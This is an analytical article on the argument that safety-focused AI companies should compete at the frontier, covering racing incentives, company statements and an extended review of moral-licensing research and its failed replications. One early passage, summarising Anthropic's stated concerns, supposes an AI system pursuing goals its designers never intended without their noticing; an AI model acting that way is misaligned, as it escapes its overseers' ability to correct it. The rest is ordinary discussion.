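# Moral licensing and the "better us than someone worse" argument at safety-focused AI companies

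## The argument for competing and the suspicion about motives

The good-actor rationale is the argument that a careful developer of artificial intelligence should compete at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise lead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as its reason for building a technology it considers dangerous. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, included a related idea in its early statements of purpose. Opponents dispute the argument's premises. Many also distrust the developers' motives, and suspect that people who see themselves as the responsible developers find risky decisions easier to accept. Psychologists call the general effect moral licensing.

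Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two sources of danger. The first is technical. A system more capable than its designers may pursue goals they never intended, and they may fail to notice, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is social. Rapid progress upsets economies and the balance of power, and it may set off races in which companies or governments deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic therefore recognized competition as a danger early on, while it was itself competing.

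### Frontier labs and safety-branded labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The word "lab" dates from when these companies were research groups. They are now large businesses, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Karpf (2026) wrote about it that September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Lawmakers need a cruder definition of the frontier. According to the National Law Review, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, and the law requires a state department to review the definitions annually. The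 good-actor rationale instead uses a relative definition, in which a lab is at the frontier if it is level with the best or close behind.

A safety-branded lab is a frontier lab that presents safety as its founding purpose, whether or not its conduct matches. Anthropic is the clearest case. It develops frontier AI, and its stated mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Google and Meta, by contrast, came to frontier AI from search and social networks, respectively.

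Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, centres its brand on safety more than any other safety-focused AI company. Its only planned product is the safe superintelligence it is named after, and it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It is harder to tell whether it is a frontier lab. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it had raised $7 billion by August 2026 but had yet to unveil a product.

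It is easier to show that OpenAI once used the good-actor rationale than that it still does. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared a primary duty to humanity and committed itself to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence safe, by which it meant autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the company's current statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and dealt with safety mostly under resilience. He still wrote that OpenAI must make safe systems, and that it may sometimes have to solve serious safety problems with others before going further. A scholar at Tufts University quoted by Fortune (2026) read an earlier change to the mission statement as a choice of profit over safety, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from a change of wording.

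### Why a safety-minded company would want to be in front

A company worried about AI could study other companies' models, lobby, or stay out. The labs have given several reasons for competing instead, but these do not all support the same position in the field.

One argument for competing concerns research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that researchers need to watch how safety properties change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. These are good reasons to have access to frontier models but weaker reasons to be first, since a lab a few months behind could do most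 of the same research. Anthropic's stated fear in 2023 was of safety researchers stuck "far behind the frontier", which is different from being second.

Another reason to compete is influence. OpenAI's Charter says the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic describes a "race to the top", in which a responsible competitor induces its rivals to raise their safety standards, for instance because good researchers prefer to work for a responsible company. This reason does favour leading, because a firm with the best model and the most customers gets more attention from rivals and governments than a firm in fifth place, and its revenue pays for the next model.

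Another argument is that the leading lab may be hard to overtake. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it works well, the lab with the best models also has the best researchers, and a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing as it ordinarily would. Anyone who expects this will care a great deal about who is ahead when it begins. The expectation could be wrong, since ideas leak and rivals copy, but it explains why people in the field talk about being first more intensely than people in most industries do.

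### The rationale in five premises

Anthropic's most compact statement of the case is in the document it uses to shape its models' values. There, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, called the company's position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less. In one sentence, the good-actor rationale is that a careful developer should compete at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise lead. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

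1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not this developer does.
2. This developer is safer than the rivals who would otherwise lead.
3. Being at the frontier lets it reduce the overall risk.
4. That reduction exceeds the harm it does by speeding up the race.
5. It will slow down or stop when safety requires it.

The compact version covers the first two and hints at the third. Anthropic has addressed the rest elsewhere. In 2023 it acknowledged that safety research on large models might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a balancing act. It also wrote that if safety proved unsolvable, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), saying the company would stop if it came to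 believe that nobody can build AI safely.

The argument relies on all five premises together, which makes it more fragile than its one-sentence version sounds. If someone is 80% confident in each premise and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8^5). That figure is too pessimistic, because the premises are related (a developer that really is safer than its rivals is also more likely to slow down when it should) and most of them can hold to a degree. A lab that never pauses might still do a lot of good through published research, but the benefits of that research alone would then have to outweigh the harm from acceleration.

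### Compared with what?

Most of these premises compare the actual world with a counterfactual one, meaning what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If a lab publishes a method for making models more honest, and a rival would have found the same method six months later, the lab's counterfactual contribution is six months of earlier use, however good the method is. Likewise, if a lab's new model pushes competitors to release theirs three months sooner, those three months count as harm the lab caused.

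Amodei has described the founding idea as reducing the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. That is the right comparison for judging the decision to found Anthropic, but not for judging whether it should continue, because closing the company now would not undo its effects. Its methods would stay published, rivals would hire its staff, and the investors it helped to excite would stay excited. Someone could coherently think that founding the company was a mistake and closing it now would be another, or that founding it was right and it should now close. Arguments about the good-actor rationale often conflate these two decisions.

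### Racing while wishing for a slowdown

Racing means developing more capable AI faster than one would if no rival could get there first. A company that hurries because it wants cures for diseases is not racing if it would hurry just as much without rivals. But if a company tests a model for two months when it would have spent six had nobody else been close, it is racing, even if it looks careful.

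A company can do this while sincerely wishing that everyone would slow down. Take a lab that cares only about a safe outcome and believes itself more careful than its one rival. Invented numbers show how it might value the four possible results:

| | The rival slows | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab slows** | 10 | 0 |
| **The lab goes fast** | 7 | 4 |

The lab most prefers a general slowdown and least prefers being left behind by the careless rival. It would slow if it were sure the rival would too, since 10 is better than 7, but it goes fast if it expects the rival to, since 4 is better than 0. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* on average and going fast is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the lab has a lower opinion of its rival and rates being left behind at −10 instead of 0, with the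 other numbers unchanged, it needs to be about 82% sure. The worse a lab thinks of its competitors, the more reassurance it needs before it will slow down. If the rival has the same table with the roles swapped, both may go fast and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by slowing.

Anthropic's own account fits this picture fairly well. Askell and colleagues wrote that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company is betting on taking part anyway. OpenAI's Charter offered a way out of the trap, at least on paper, by committing OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to success first and to help it instead. Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside.

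Public appeals for a slowdown are weaker evidence than they look. If going fast while the rival slows were worth 12 in the table instead of 7, a lab would still prefer a general slowdown to a general race, 10 against 4, and could honestly say so. But it would do better by going fast whatever the rival did, so it would be tempted to break any agreement that nobody enforced. A lab with either payoff could therefore publish the same essay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published such an appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and made most of his plan conditional on other companies and governments joining in. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. Karpf pointed out that the company asking for the slowdown was also the one winning. A leader has ordinary commercial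 reasons to like a slower contest.

### Justifying a belief and explaining it

Whereas Karpf's point is about interests, the licensing suspicion is that people at a safety-branded lab accept risks they would otherwise refuse because they already see themselves as the responsible developers. This could happen without anyone lying. It is also not quite the same as motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, reported motivated reasoning in himself after leaving Anthropic, while granting that its founders were sincere. Moral licensing has been studied in its own experiments, but it is an open question whether their results apply to companies at all.

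Even if the suspicion is correct and helps to explain why people at these labs believe the good-actor rationale, or act on it so readily, it leaves open whether the rationale is sound. Consider a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation and advises a patient to have one. The fee may well explain the advice, but whether the patient needs surgery has to be judged from the scan. The surgeon may be influenced by the money and still be right about the tumour, while a colleague on a fixed salary may sincerely misread the same scan and send the patient home.

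Something like the first case has already happened in AI. When Anthropic forecast rapid progress in 2023, it conceded that its work on AI development might have biased it. It may have been biased, but progress was still rapid.

Motives still matter to a patient who cannot read a scan, because the patient has little to go on except the surgeon's word. The surgeon's fee is then a good reason to get a second opinion. Outsiders are often in that position with frontier labs. They can use public facts about chips, money and rival companies to argue about whether someone else would build advanced AI. It is much harder for them to check whether one lab is more careful than another, so they have to rely largely on the lab's own testimony. Evidence of bias is a reason to trust that testimony less, but it doesn't show that the testimony is false.

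The psychology also bears directly on two of the premises: that this developer is safer than its rivals, and that it will slow down or stop when safety requires it. Both are claims about how particular people behave under pressure. If thinking of oneself as responsible does make risky choices easier, both claims are less likely to be true, especially at the companies where that self-image is strongest. This doesn't affect the premise that someone will build advanced AI anyway, because that depends on what everyone else would do.

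## Moral licensing: what it is and how well it replicates

Moral licensing is a hypothesised effect in which acting well, or seeing oneself as good, makes later bad or risky conduct more likely. Psychologists have looked for it mostly in short experiments on individuals. The experimenter asks one group to do, recall or imagine something good, gives another group a neutral task, and then gives everyone a chance to behave well or badly. Psychologists call the result licensing if the first group behaves worse on average than the second, and moral consistency if it behaves better.

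Moral licensing experiments use a control group because good and bad behaviour often occur in the same person without one causing the other. A man who gives to charity and cheats on his taxes might well have cheated anyway. To show that giving made a difference, researchers must compare people who gave with similar people who had no chance to give, and nobody can run that comparison on a single company's history.

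### Credits and credentials

In *Moral self-licensing*, Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) asked whether good deeds change how a later bad deed looks (moral credentials) or balance it out (moral credits).

Moral credits are the licensing mechanism in which good deeds build a balance that later bad deeds draw down. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) explains the idea with a baseline, which is a person's usual level of moral self-regard, high or low. A good deed lifts her above it. A bad deed would then only bring her back towards it, so she can do it and still think of herself as she normally does. She knows that the act is wrong but feels that her good deed offsets it. Conversely, someone who has behaved badly falls below her baseline and does something good to get back to it, which psychologists call moral cleansing.

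Moral credentials are the licensing mechanism in which good deeds make a later doubtful act look innocent. A person's good deed serves as evidence about her character and isn't used up. Suppose she later wants to favour a male applicant, which could come from prejudice or from an honest view of the job. Because she has evidence that she isn't prejudiced, she believes her motive is honest and worries less that the choice would make her sexist or look sexist. She goes ahead and doesn't think she has done anything wrong.

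If licensing works through credits, the licence should run out, and it should cover clear wrongs as well as ambiguous ones. Credentials need not run out, but they should help only when the later act is ambiguous, since a record of fairness doesn't make theft look innocent. To test whether ambiguity matters, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, had two coders rate how clearly each outcome in the existing experiments reflected on a person's character. They found no reliable difference in the licensing effect between clear-cut and ambiguous acts. This result fits poorly with the credentials account, although participants may not have seen the acts as the coders did.

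At a safety-minded developer, someone relying on moral credits would think something like "we have done enough for safety that one hasty release is acceptable". Someone relying on moral credentials would think something closer to "careful people like us wouldn't release something dangerous, so this release must be fine". The second person is less likely to catch herself because, unlike the first, she doesn't see anything to excuse.

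### The founding experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) started this line of research with three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, students judged whether five insulting statements about women were right or wrong. One group read statements about "most women", for example that most women are not really smart, and the other read the same statements about "some women". The "most" versions are easier to reject, and students rejected 4.15 of them on average, compared with 2.49 of the "some" versions. The students who read the "most" versions therefore had more evidence that they were not sexist.

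Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed a salesman for building sites, and rated whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men, the "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3, and a third group that had seen no statements 4.5. The difference appeared only among the men. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them. To check whether merely reading crude sexism had made the men more sexist, they asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous the statements were without agreeing or disagreeing, and found that reading alone had no effect.

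In the second experiment, 132 students earned their credentials by picking one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the control group, and the other four were always white men. Students then judged either the cement job or a post in a rural police force whose officers were hostile to Black colleagues. Those who had been able to hire the woman or the Black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer than the control group did (4.8 against 4.4), and this time women showed the effect too. Picking the obviously best applicant is almost no evidence of a person's attitudes, but it seemed to be enough to produce the effect.

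Monin and Miller proposed that credentials lower people's fear of seeming prejudiced, so they express an inclination they already had. On this account, credentials don't create a desire to discriminate. The groups differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, the averages stayed near the middle, and the "bad conduct" was an opinion about an imaginary job vacancy.

*Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009) measured donations rather than opinions. Participants copied out nine words and used them in a short story about themselves. The words were positive traits such as "caring" and "generous", negative traits such as "greedy" and "disloyal", or neutral nouns such as "book" and "keys". The experimenters then invited participants to pledge a small donation to charity. Those who had written about their good traits pledged one fifth as much as those who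 had written about their bad ones. A second experiment compared stories about oneself with stories about someone else, and Sachdeva and colleagues attributed the effect to a change in how people saw themselves. In a third, participants imagined managing a factory under an agreement to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time, and those who had written positive stories about themselves chose to run the filters less.

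These results became the standard evidence for moral credits, but the famous factor of five compares people who had just praised themselves with people who had just criticized themselves, and guilt in the second group could explain the whole gap. The right test of licensing compares the self-praise group with the neutral group. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues calculated in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) that this difference was about 0.6 standard deviations in both the donation and the factory experiments. With only 14 to 17 people in each group, the margins of error on both figures included zero.

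### Good deeds still to come and bad deeds passed up

Two variants of the effect come closer to the position of a safety-branded lab. One is prospective licensing, in which the good deed lies in the future. In *Prospective moral licensing*, Cascio and Plant (2015) ran four studies in which some participants expected to take part in a fundraiser or give blood. Participants then made a decision that could show racial bias in two of the studies, and answered questions about racial attitudes in the other two. Those who expected to do a good deed showed more bias. Cascio and Plant wrote that people "gain moral credits for actions they anticipate doing" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*).

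If this holds up, planning a good deed can license a person to behave worse, even if she never does the deed. A developer's promise to stop when safety requires it is a plan of this kind, especially if the condition for stopping is remote or the developer itself judges when it has been met. However, the evidence isn't strong. In the experiments that Rotella and colleagues collected, intended good deeds produced an average licensing effect of 0.53 standard deviations, the largest for any method of inducing it. But that average came from only five results and 553 people, and it wasn't corrected for the tendency of mainly positive findings to be published.

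The other variant is counterfactual licensing, in which the credit comes from a bad deed one could have done but didn't. Effron, Miller and Monin (2012) reported that white participants who could point to racist options they had passed up were afterwards more willing to favour white people in hiring and in dividing money. They also found that people whose sense of being unprejudiced was under threat remembered passing up more racist options than they had. The review *When virtue leads to villainy* (Effron and Conway, 2015) lists reflection on such forgone deeds among the things sufficient for a licence.

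Counterfactual licensing is unusually easy, because almost anyone can think of something worse they might have done. A developer that tests a model for two months can compare this with releasing it untested, and ordinary caution then starts to feel like a sacrifice. The memory result is even more worrying, because it suggests that people invent the worse option when they need one.

When someone displays virtue and then does something doubtful, the display may not have caused the act. She may have displayed virtue because she expected to do the doubtful thing. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told participants in advance that they would be doing something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black applicant. The participants responded by first trying to show that they weren't racist.

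### How licensing differs from similar explanations

People who accuse the labs of moral licensing often mean a different psychological idea that overlaps with it. Hypocrisy is professing a standard but exempting oneself from it. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a slanted way, and Zarkesh reported this in himself after leaving Anthropic. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that would normally stop them from doing harm. Two of these also overlap with licensing. In moral justification, a person presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. In advantageous comparison, the person compares the act with something worse that others do.

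An engineer might hold back a product at her own expense one year because she found a defect, then approve the next product a year later after two weeks of testing instead of the usual four. Each idea would explain the second decision differently and implies that something different would change it.

| | Why she approves the product | What would make her test for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | After last year she has earned some leeway, or she clearly isn't the careless type | Never having made last year's sacrifice |
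| Hypocrisy | She tells everyone else to test for four weeks and exempts herself | Having to follow the rule she preaches |
| Motivated reasoning | She wants the launch, so thin results look reassuring to her | Having nothing to gain from the launch |
| Moral justification | The product will save lives, which makes the shortcut right | Learning that it will save nobody |
| Advantageous comparison | Competitors test for one day, so two weeks looks responsible | Competitors testing for six weeks |

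Moral consistency doesn't explain her decision. If it did, last year's sacrifice would have taught her that she is someone who puts safety first, and she would have insisted on the full four weeks.

Several of these can operate at once, and they look much the same from outside. The difference matters because taking away the engineer's bonus would help if her trouble is motivated reasoning, but not if it is licensing.

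As an argument, the good-actor rationale resembles Bandura's two ideas more than it resembles licensing. It refers to a worthy purpose and to worse competitors, so a developer with no good deeds to its name could use it just as well. As with the surgeon's fee, this resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong, since the engineer's competitors may really test for one day and her product may really save lives. Counterfactual licensing is the kind of licensing closest to advantageous comparison, but the engineer would be comparing herself with a worse version of her own past conduct instead of with other people.

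### What an effect size means

Psychologists usually report these results as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The g measure includes a slight correction for small samples. A d of 0.3 is easier for most people to understand when converted into the probability that a randomly chosen licensed person behaves worse than a randomly chosen control.

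If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve with the same spread, it can be scored so that higher is worse, the licensed group averages *d*, the control group averages 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The licensed person's score minus the control's then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. The chance that the licensed person behaves worse is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

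If licensing had no effect, a randomly chosen licensed person would behave worse than a randomly chosen control 50% of the time. An effect size of 0.18 raises that to about 55%, and 0.51 raises it to about 64%. Even at 0.51, which psychologists regard as medium-sized, the licensed person would behave better than the control in more than a third of pairs. Small shifts can matter when the stakes are very high or the same kind of decision recurs often, but they do little to explain why a particular person made a particular choice.

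### The replications

By the mid-2010s, moral licensing looked well established. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a d of 0.31, or about 59% on the scale above. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found almost the same figure, 0.32, from 106 effects. But a meta-analysis averages only the studies that researchers can find, and by then people who repeated individual experiments with larger samples were having trouble reproducing the results.

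Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the donation and factory experiments using the original materials. They tested 105 Dutch students on the first, 150 on the second, and then 940 Americans online on both. Writing about one's good traits made no significant difference compared with the neutral group in any of the three samples. When they pooled their results with the two originals, the average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35. Americans who wrote about their bad traits did give more, which fits the suspicion that guilt accounted for much of the original gap. Around half of the participants didn't write about themselves as instructed, but excluding them didn't restore the effect. This way of inducing licensing doesn't seem to work.

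Monin and Miller's experiments did better, at least at first. Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at many sites ran the same set of experiments, found licensing in the expected direction with 3,134 participants. The effect size was 0.15, but Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues put the original at 0.87 in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. With the original effect, a random participant from the licensing group would show more of the licensed behavior than a random control participant 73% of the time. With the Many Labs 3 effect, that falls to 54%.

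A more recent replication found less support for moral licensing. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the five applicants on 932 Americans online. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone knew the results. For ethnicity, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on whom they excluded. For gender, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, a fairly large effect in the opposite direction to the one licensing predicts. People who had been able to hire a woman leaned less towards men for the cement job. Perhaps Americans in the 2020s interpret a question about whether a job suits men differently from Princeton students around 2000. If so, the gender test no longer measures what it once did, and its result is somewhat weaker evidence against licensing.

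### Publication bias

Publication bias probably explains much of the gap between the average effect of 0.31 across 91 studies and how little careful replications keep finding. This is the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave other results unpublished.

Suppose a hundred teams test an effect that doesn't exist, each comparing two groups of 15 people. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. About five teams will get a significant result by luck, two or three of them in the expected direction. With groups this small, a difference must exceed about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If journals publish only those two or three papers, every published effect will be large, and so will their average. Researchers can produce more false positives without meaning to cheat,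 for instance by collecting data until the result becomes significant or by deciding afterwards which odd cases to leave out.

This kind of selection makes published effects larger in small studies than in large ones, because small studies can reliably detect only big effects. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, looked for that pattern in Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data. They first corrected some mistakes, including an effect of about 0.5 that appeared twice, both times as more than 3, and merged results that came from the same participants. That left 76 effects with an average of 0.27. They then applied two corrections for publication bias.

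One correction, called PET-PEESE, fits a line through the effects:

effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so *a* is the expected effect in a perfectly precise study. Kuper and Bott found a slope *b* of 1.36 and an *a* of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. On that line, the expected effect is about 0.45 for a study with 15 people per group and about 0.04 for one with 500 per group.

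The other correction, a selection model, estimates how likely a non-significant study is to get published and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.29.

These estimates are rather different, and Kuper and Bott discussed how each could be wrong. The line can overcorrect because it treats every link between small samples and large effects as bias. Researchers who rightly expect a large effect may recruit fewer people, though nobody in this field seems able to predict which effects will be large. The selection model assumes a sharp cutoff at the 5% threshold, but licensing researchers sometimes treated near misses as support. When Kuper and Bott allowed for a looser threshold, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or below, but they tried this only after seeing the first results. Values between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both corrections, and the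 0.15 from Many Labs 3 falls in that range. Either a very small average effect or none is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence up to 2019.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues reran a random sample of published experiments, whereas statistical corrections only reweight old studies. They started from 224 articles, identified about 110 experiments that could run online, and assigned randomly chosen ones to doctoral students. The students fixed their methods in advance and aimed for two and a half times the original sample size. Random selection matters because people who pick a study to replicate tend to pick one they already doubt.

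The replication effort produced 25 findings. Among the original findings, 73% had shown licensing, 4% consistency and the rest no significant effect. In the new data, 8% showed licensing (two findings, one of them only marginally significant), 20% consistency and 72% no significant effect. About 64% of the replications pointed in the same direction as the original, so there may be a weak effect.

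Donnelly and colleagues also calculated the original studies' power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. The median original had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported and an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the repetition found. The 73% success rate therefore looks suspicious, because studies with this much power should have failed more often even if every reported effect had been real.

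### When good deeds lead to more good deeds

Consistency did better than licensing in that audit, and it has a longer history in psychology. In "foot in the door" experiments, people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Ferguson and colleagues cite a case in which people who helped promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. They argue that earlier meta-analyses were biased toward licensing because they included only experiments whose researchers expected it. Experiments with the same structure whose researchers expected consistency were equally good tests, but they belonged to a different literature and were left out.

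Ferguson and colleagues' own meta-analysis covered both kinds, with 217 effects and 31,242 participants. A good deed reliably led to licensing only in experiments that measured whether people then did something bad, such as cheating, where the effect was 0.25. It reliably led to consistency only in foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help, where the effect was larger, at 0.44. In other kinds of experiment that measured whether people did less good, such as by giving less to charity, they found no reliable effect in either direction. They acknowledge that existing theories don't readily explain this pattern. Releasing a risky product is more like doing something bad than like giving less to charity, so the pattern offers some support for the suspicion that developers engage in moral licensing.

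Monin and Miller proposed a way to reconcile moral licensing with people's tendency to act consistently with their past behaviour. If someone has helped when it was easy, refusing when it is hard would undermine the meaning of her earlier help, so she stays consistent. When the later act is ambiguous, the earlier one shapes how it is interpreted, so she feels free to do it. On this account, a person who prides herself on caution should find it harder than others to do something plainly reckless, but easier to do something only arguably reckless.

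Other researchers have suggested that a good deed licenses worse behaviour afterwards if it took little sacrifice, but encourages more good behaviour if it took a lot. They have also suggested that people relax when they think of a good deed as progress towards a goal, but not when they think of it as a commitment. Someone who gave up a good job to work on safety would then be unlikely to show licensing. These suggestions are plausible, but Donnelly and colleagues, who list them, say it is poorly understood when each effect occurs. With so many proposed conditions, it is also easy to find one afterwards that fits whatever happened.

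### Who is watching

Rotella and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the failures. They gathered 155 effects, many of them unpublished, from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The uncorrected average effect was 0.21, with published effects averaging 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02. After they corrected for publication bias, the overall effect was about zero. They then sorted the experiments by whether anyone was watching the participants.

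| | Effects | Participants | Average g | g after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody observing | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others nearby, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Directly observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

People who answered the experimenter in person, or knew that someone would see their answers, showed a medium-sized licensing effect, while people on their own showed none. Rotella and colleagues concluded that licensing is mainly social and works through reputation. A good reputation takes less effort to keep than to build, so someone whose good deed others have seen can behave a little worse afterward, without necessarily calculating this consciously.

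Observers do seem to give that sort of credit. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run or an affair less severely if they knew the culprit had helped the homeless, and employees tolerated more abuse from bosses who had behaved well before.

The reputation account also explains why so many replications failed. Psychologists moved much of their work online during these years, and online participants usually have no audience. Before correcting for bias, Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 for in-person experiments and 0.09 for online ones. All the experiments in Donnelly's audit ran online, so if licensing needs an audience, the audit was unlikely to find it.

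The 0.51 estimate is tentative. It comes from 11 effects, each based on about 50 people, and its margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.79. A study with 25 people in each of two groups needs a difference of about 0.57 to reach statistical significance, so an uncorrected average of 0.65 is roughly what we would see if only studies that reached significance by chance had been published. The correction is meant to account for this, but it relies on very few studies, and the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 when the team varied its starting assumptions. Experiments also weren't assigned to the observed group at random, so they may differ from the others in ways that nobody coded. The finding of roughly no effect among unobserved people rests on far more data, but those experiments varied widely, and Rotella and colleagues consider the question of self-image still open.

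An old result also points the other way. Monin and Miller's third experiment tested whether credentials reassure other people or the person who holds them. Some students chose the Black applicant in front of one experimenter, then answered the police question for a second, who brought what seemed to be an unrelated questionnaire and knew nothing of their earlier choice. If reputation were the cause, the licence should have disappeared. But these students averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for those with a single experimenter and 4.2 for those without credentials. This looks like good evidence for self-image, but the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it is weak evidence after the failures of much larger studies.

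People who suspect safety-branded labs of moral licensing usually assume it works through self-image, the version with the weakest experimental support. If licensing works through reputation instead, it depends on whether others know of a person's good record and are inclined to trust it, whatever she thinks of herself. She would then relax her standards most in front of people who already admire her, and only as far as they would overlook. Her good deeds would give her no licence in front of people who didn't know of them or gave her no credit for them.

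## Can a company's good works license its bad ones?

Moral licensing can affect a company's conduct only through people, because a company has no self-image. Its leaders might treat the firm's good record as evidence of their own good character and relax their standards. Its employees might feel licensed by the good deeds of their colleagues or employer without having done anything good themselves. Outsiders, such as regulators and customers, might judge an admired firm more leniently, so that misconduct does the firm less harm.

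Each of these routes depends on conditions that were automatically met in the experiments on individuals, where the same person did the good deed and made the later choice, usually within minutes. In a company, one department may run the charity programme while another decides years later whether to sell a faulty product, and lawyers, budgets and committees limit how much any one person's feelings can affect the decision. Leaders' sense of licence can influence the firm's conduct only if they take credit for what the firm did and have enough freedom to act on how they feel. Employees have to identify with the firm closely enough for its good deeds to feel like their own. Outsiders' leniency can affect what the firm does only if managers expect it.

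Management researchers call a firm's voluntary good works corporate social responsibility, or CSR. The term covers gifts to charity and cleaner or more useful products. Most research on licensing in companies examines whether CSR comes before misconduct by the firm or its staff.

### Leaders and the firm's record

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, is often used as an example of corporate moral licensing. According to the review *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, its chief executive Kenneth Lay spent heavily on donations and university chairs, became a leading figure in American philanthropy, and built up moral credit that the company later exchanged for irresponsible behaviour. But many companies give generously and never commit fraud, and nobody knows whether Lay would have behaved better if he had given less. He may also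 have given money simply to look generous while the company hid its fraud.

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that those with more corporate social responsibility tended to behave less responsibly afterwards, which they attributed to moral credits earned from the earlier good works. According to a University of California article by Nealon, the pattern was stronger at firms whose chief executives tried to put forth a moral image. Ormiston and Wong call this public display of morality "moral identity symbolization".

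This is the firm-level result closest to the suspicion about safety-branded labs, whose leaders talk a lot about responsibility. But it is a correlation among 49 firms, and comparing types of chief executive divides that small sample further. The public moralizing may not have contributed to the misconduct, since a chief executive who sees trouble coming might display her virtue in advance, as participants in research by Merritt, Effron and colleagues did.

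Kotchen and Moon, in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested the opposite order, in which firms do good to offset earlier harm. They followed nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies over 15 years and found that companies that did more harm also did more good. The link was stronger in industries under more public scrutiny. Firms with poor corporate governance mostly responded with good works in other areas instead of improving their governance. Kotchen and Moon called the relationship causal in their 2011 working paper but dropped the word from the abstract of the version published in 2012.

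This would be moral cleansing in an individual, but in a company it could simply be public relations, and the role of scrutiny suggests that it often is. Either way, it's a problem for Ormiston and Wong's study. If an oil company has a spill every other year and makes a large donation after each one, every donation also comes before the next spill. A researcher who compares CSR in one year with misconduct in the next will find what looks like licensing, even though the donations don't cause the spills.

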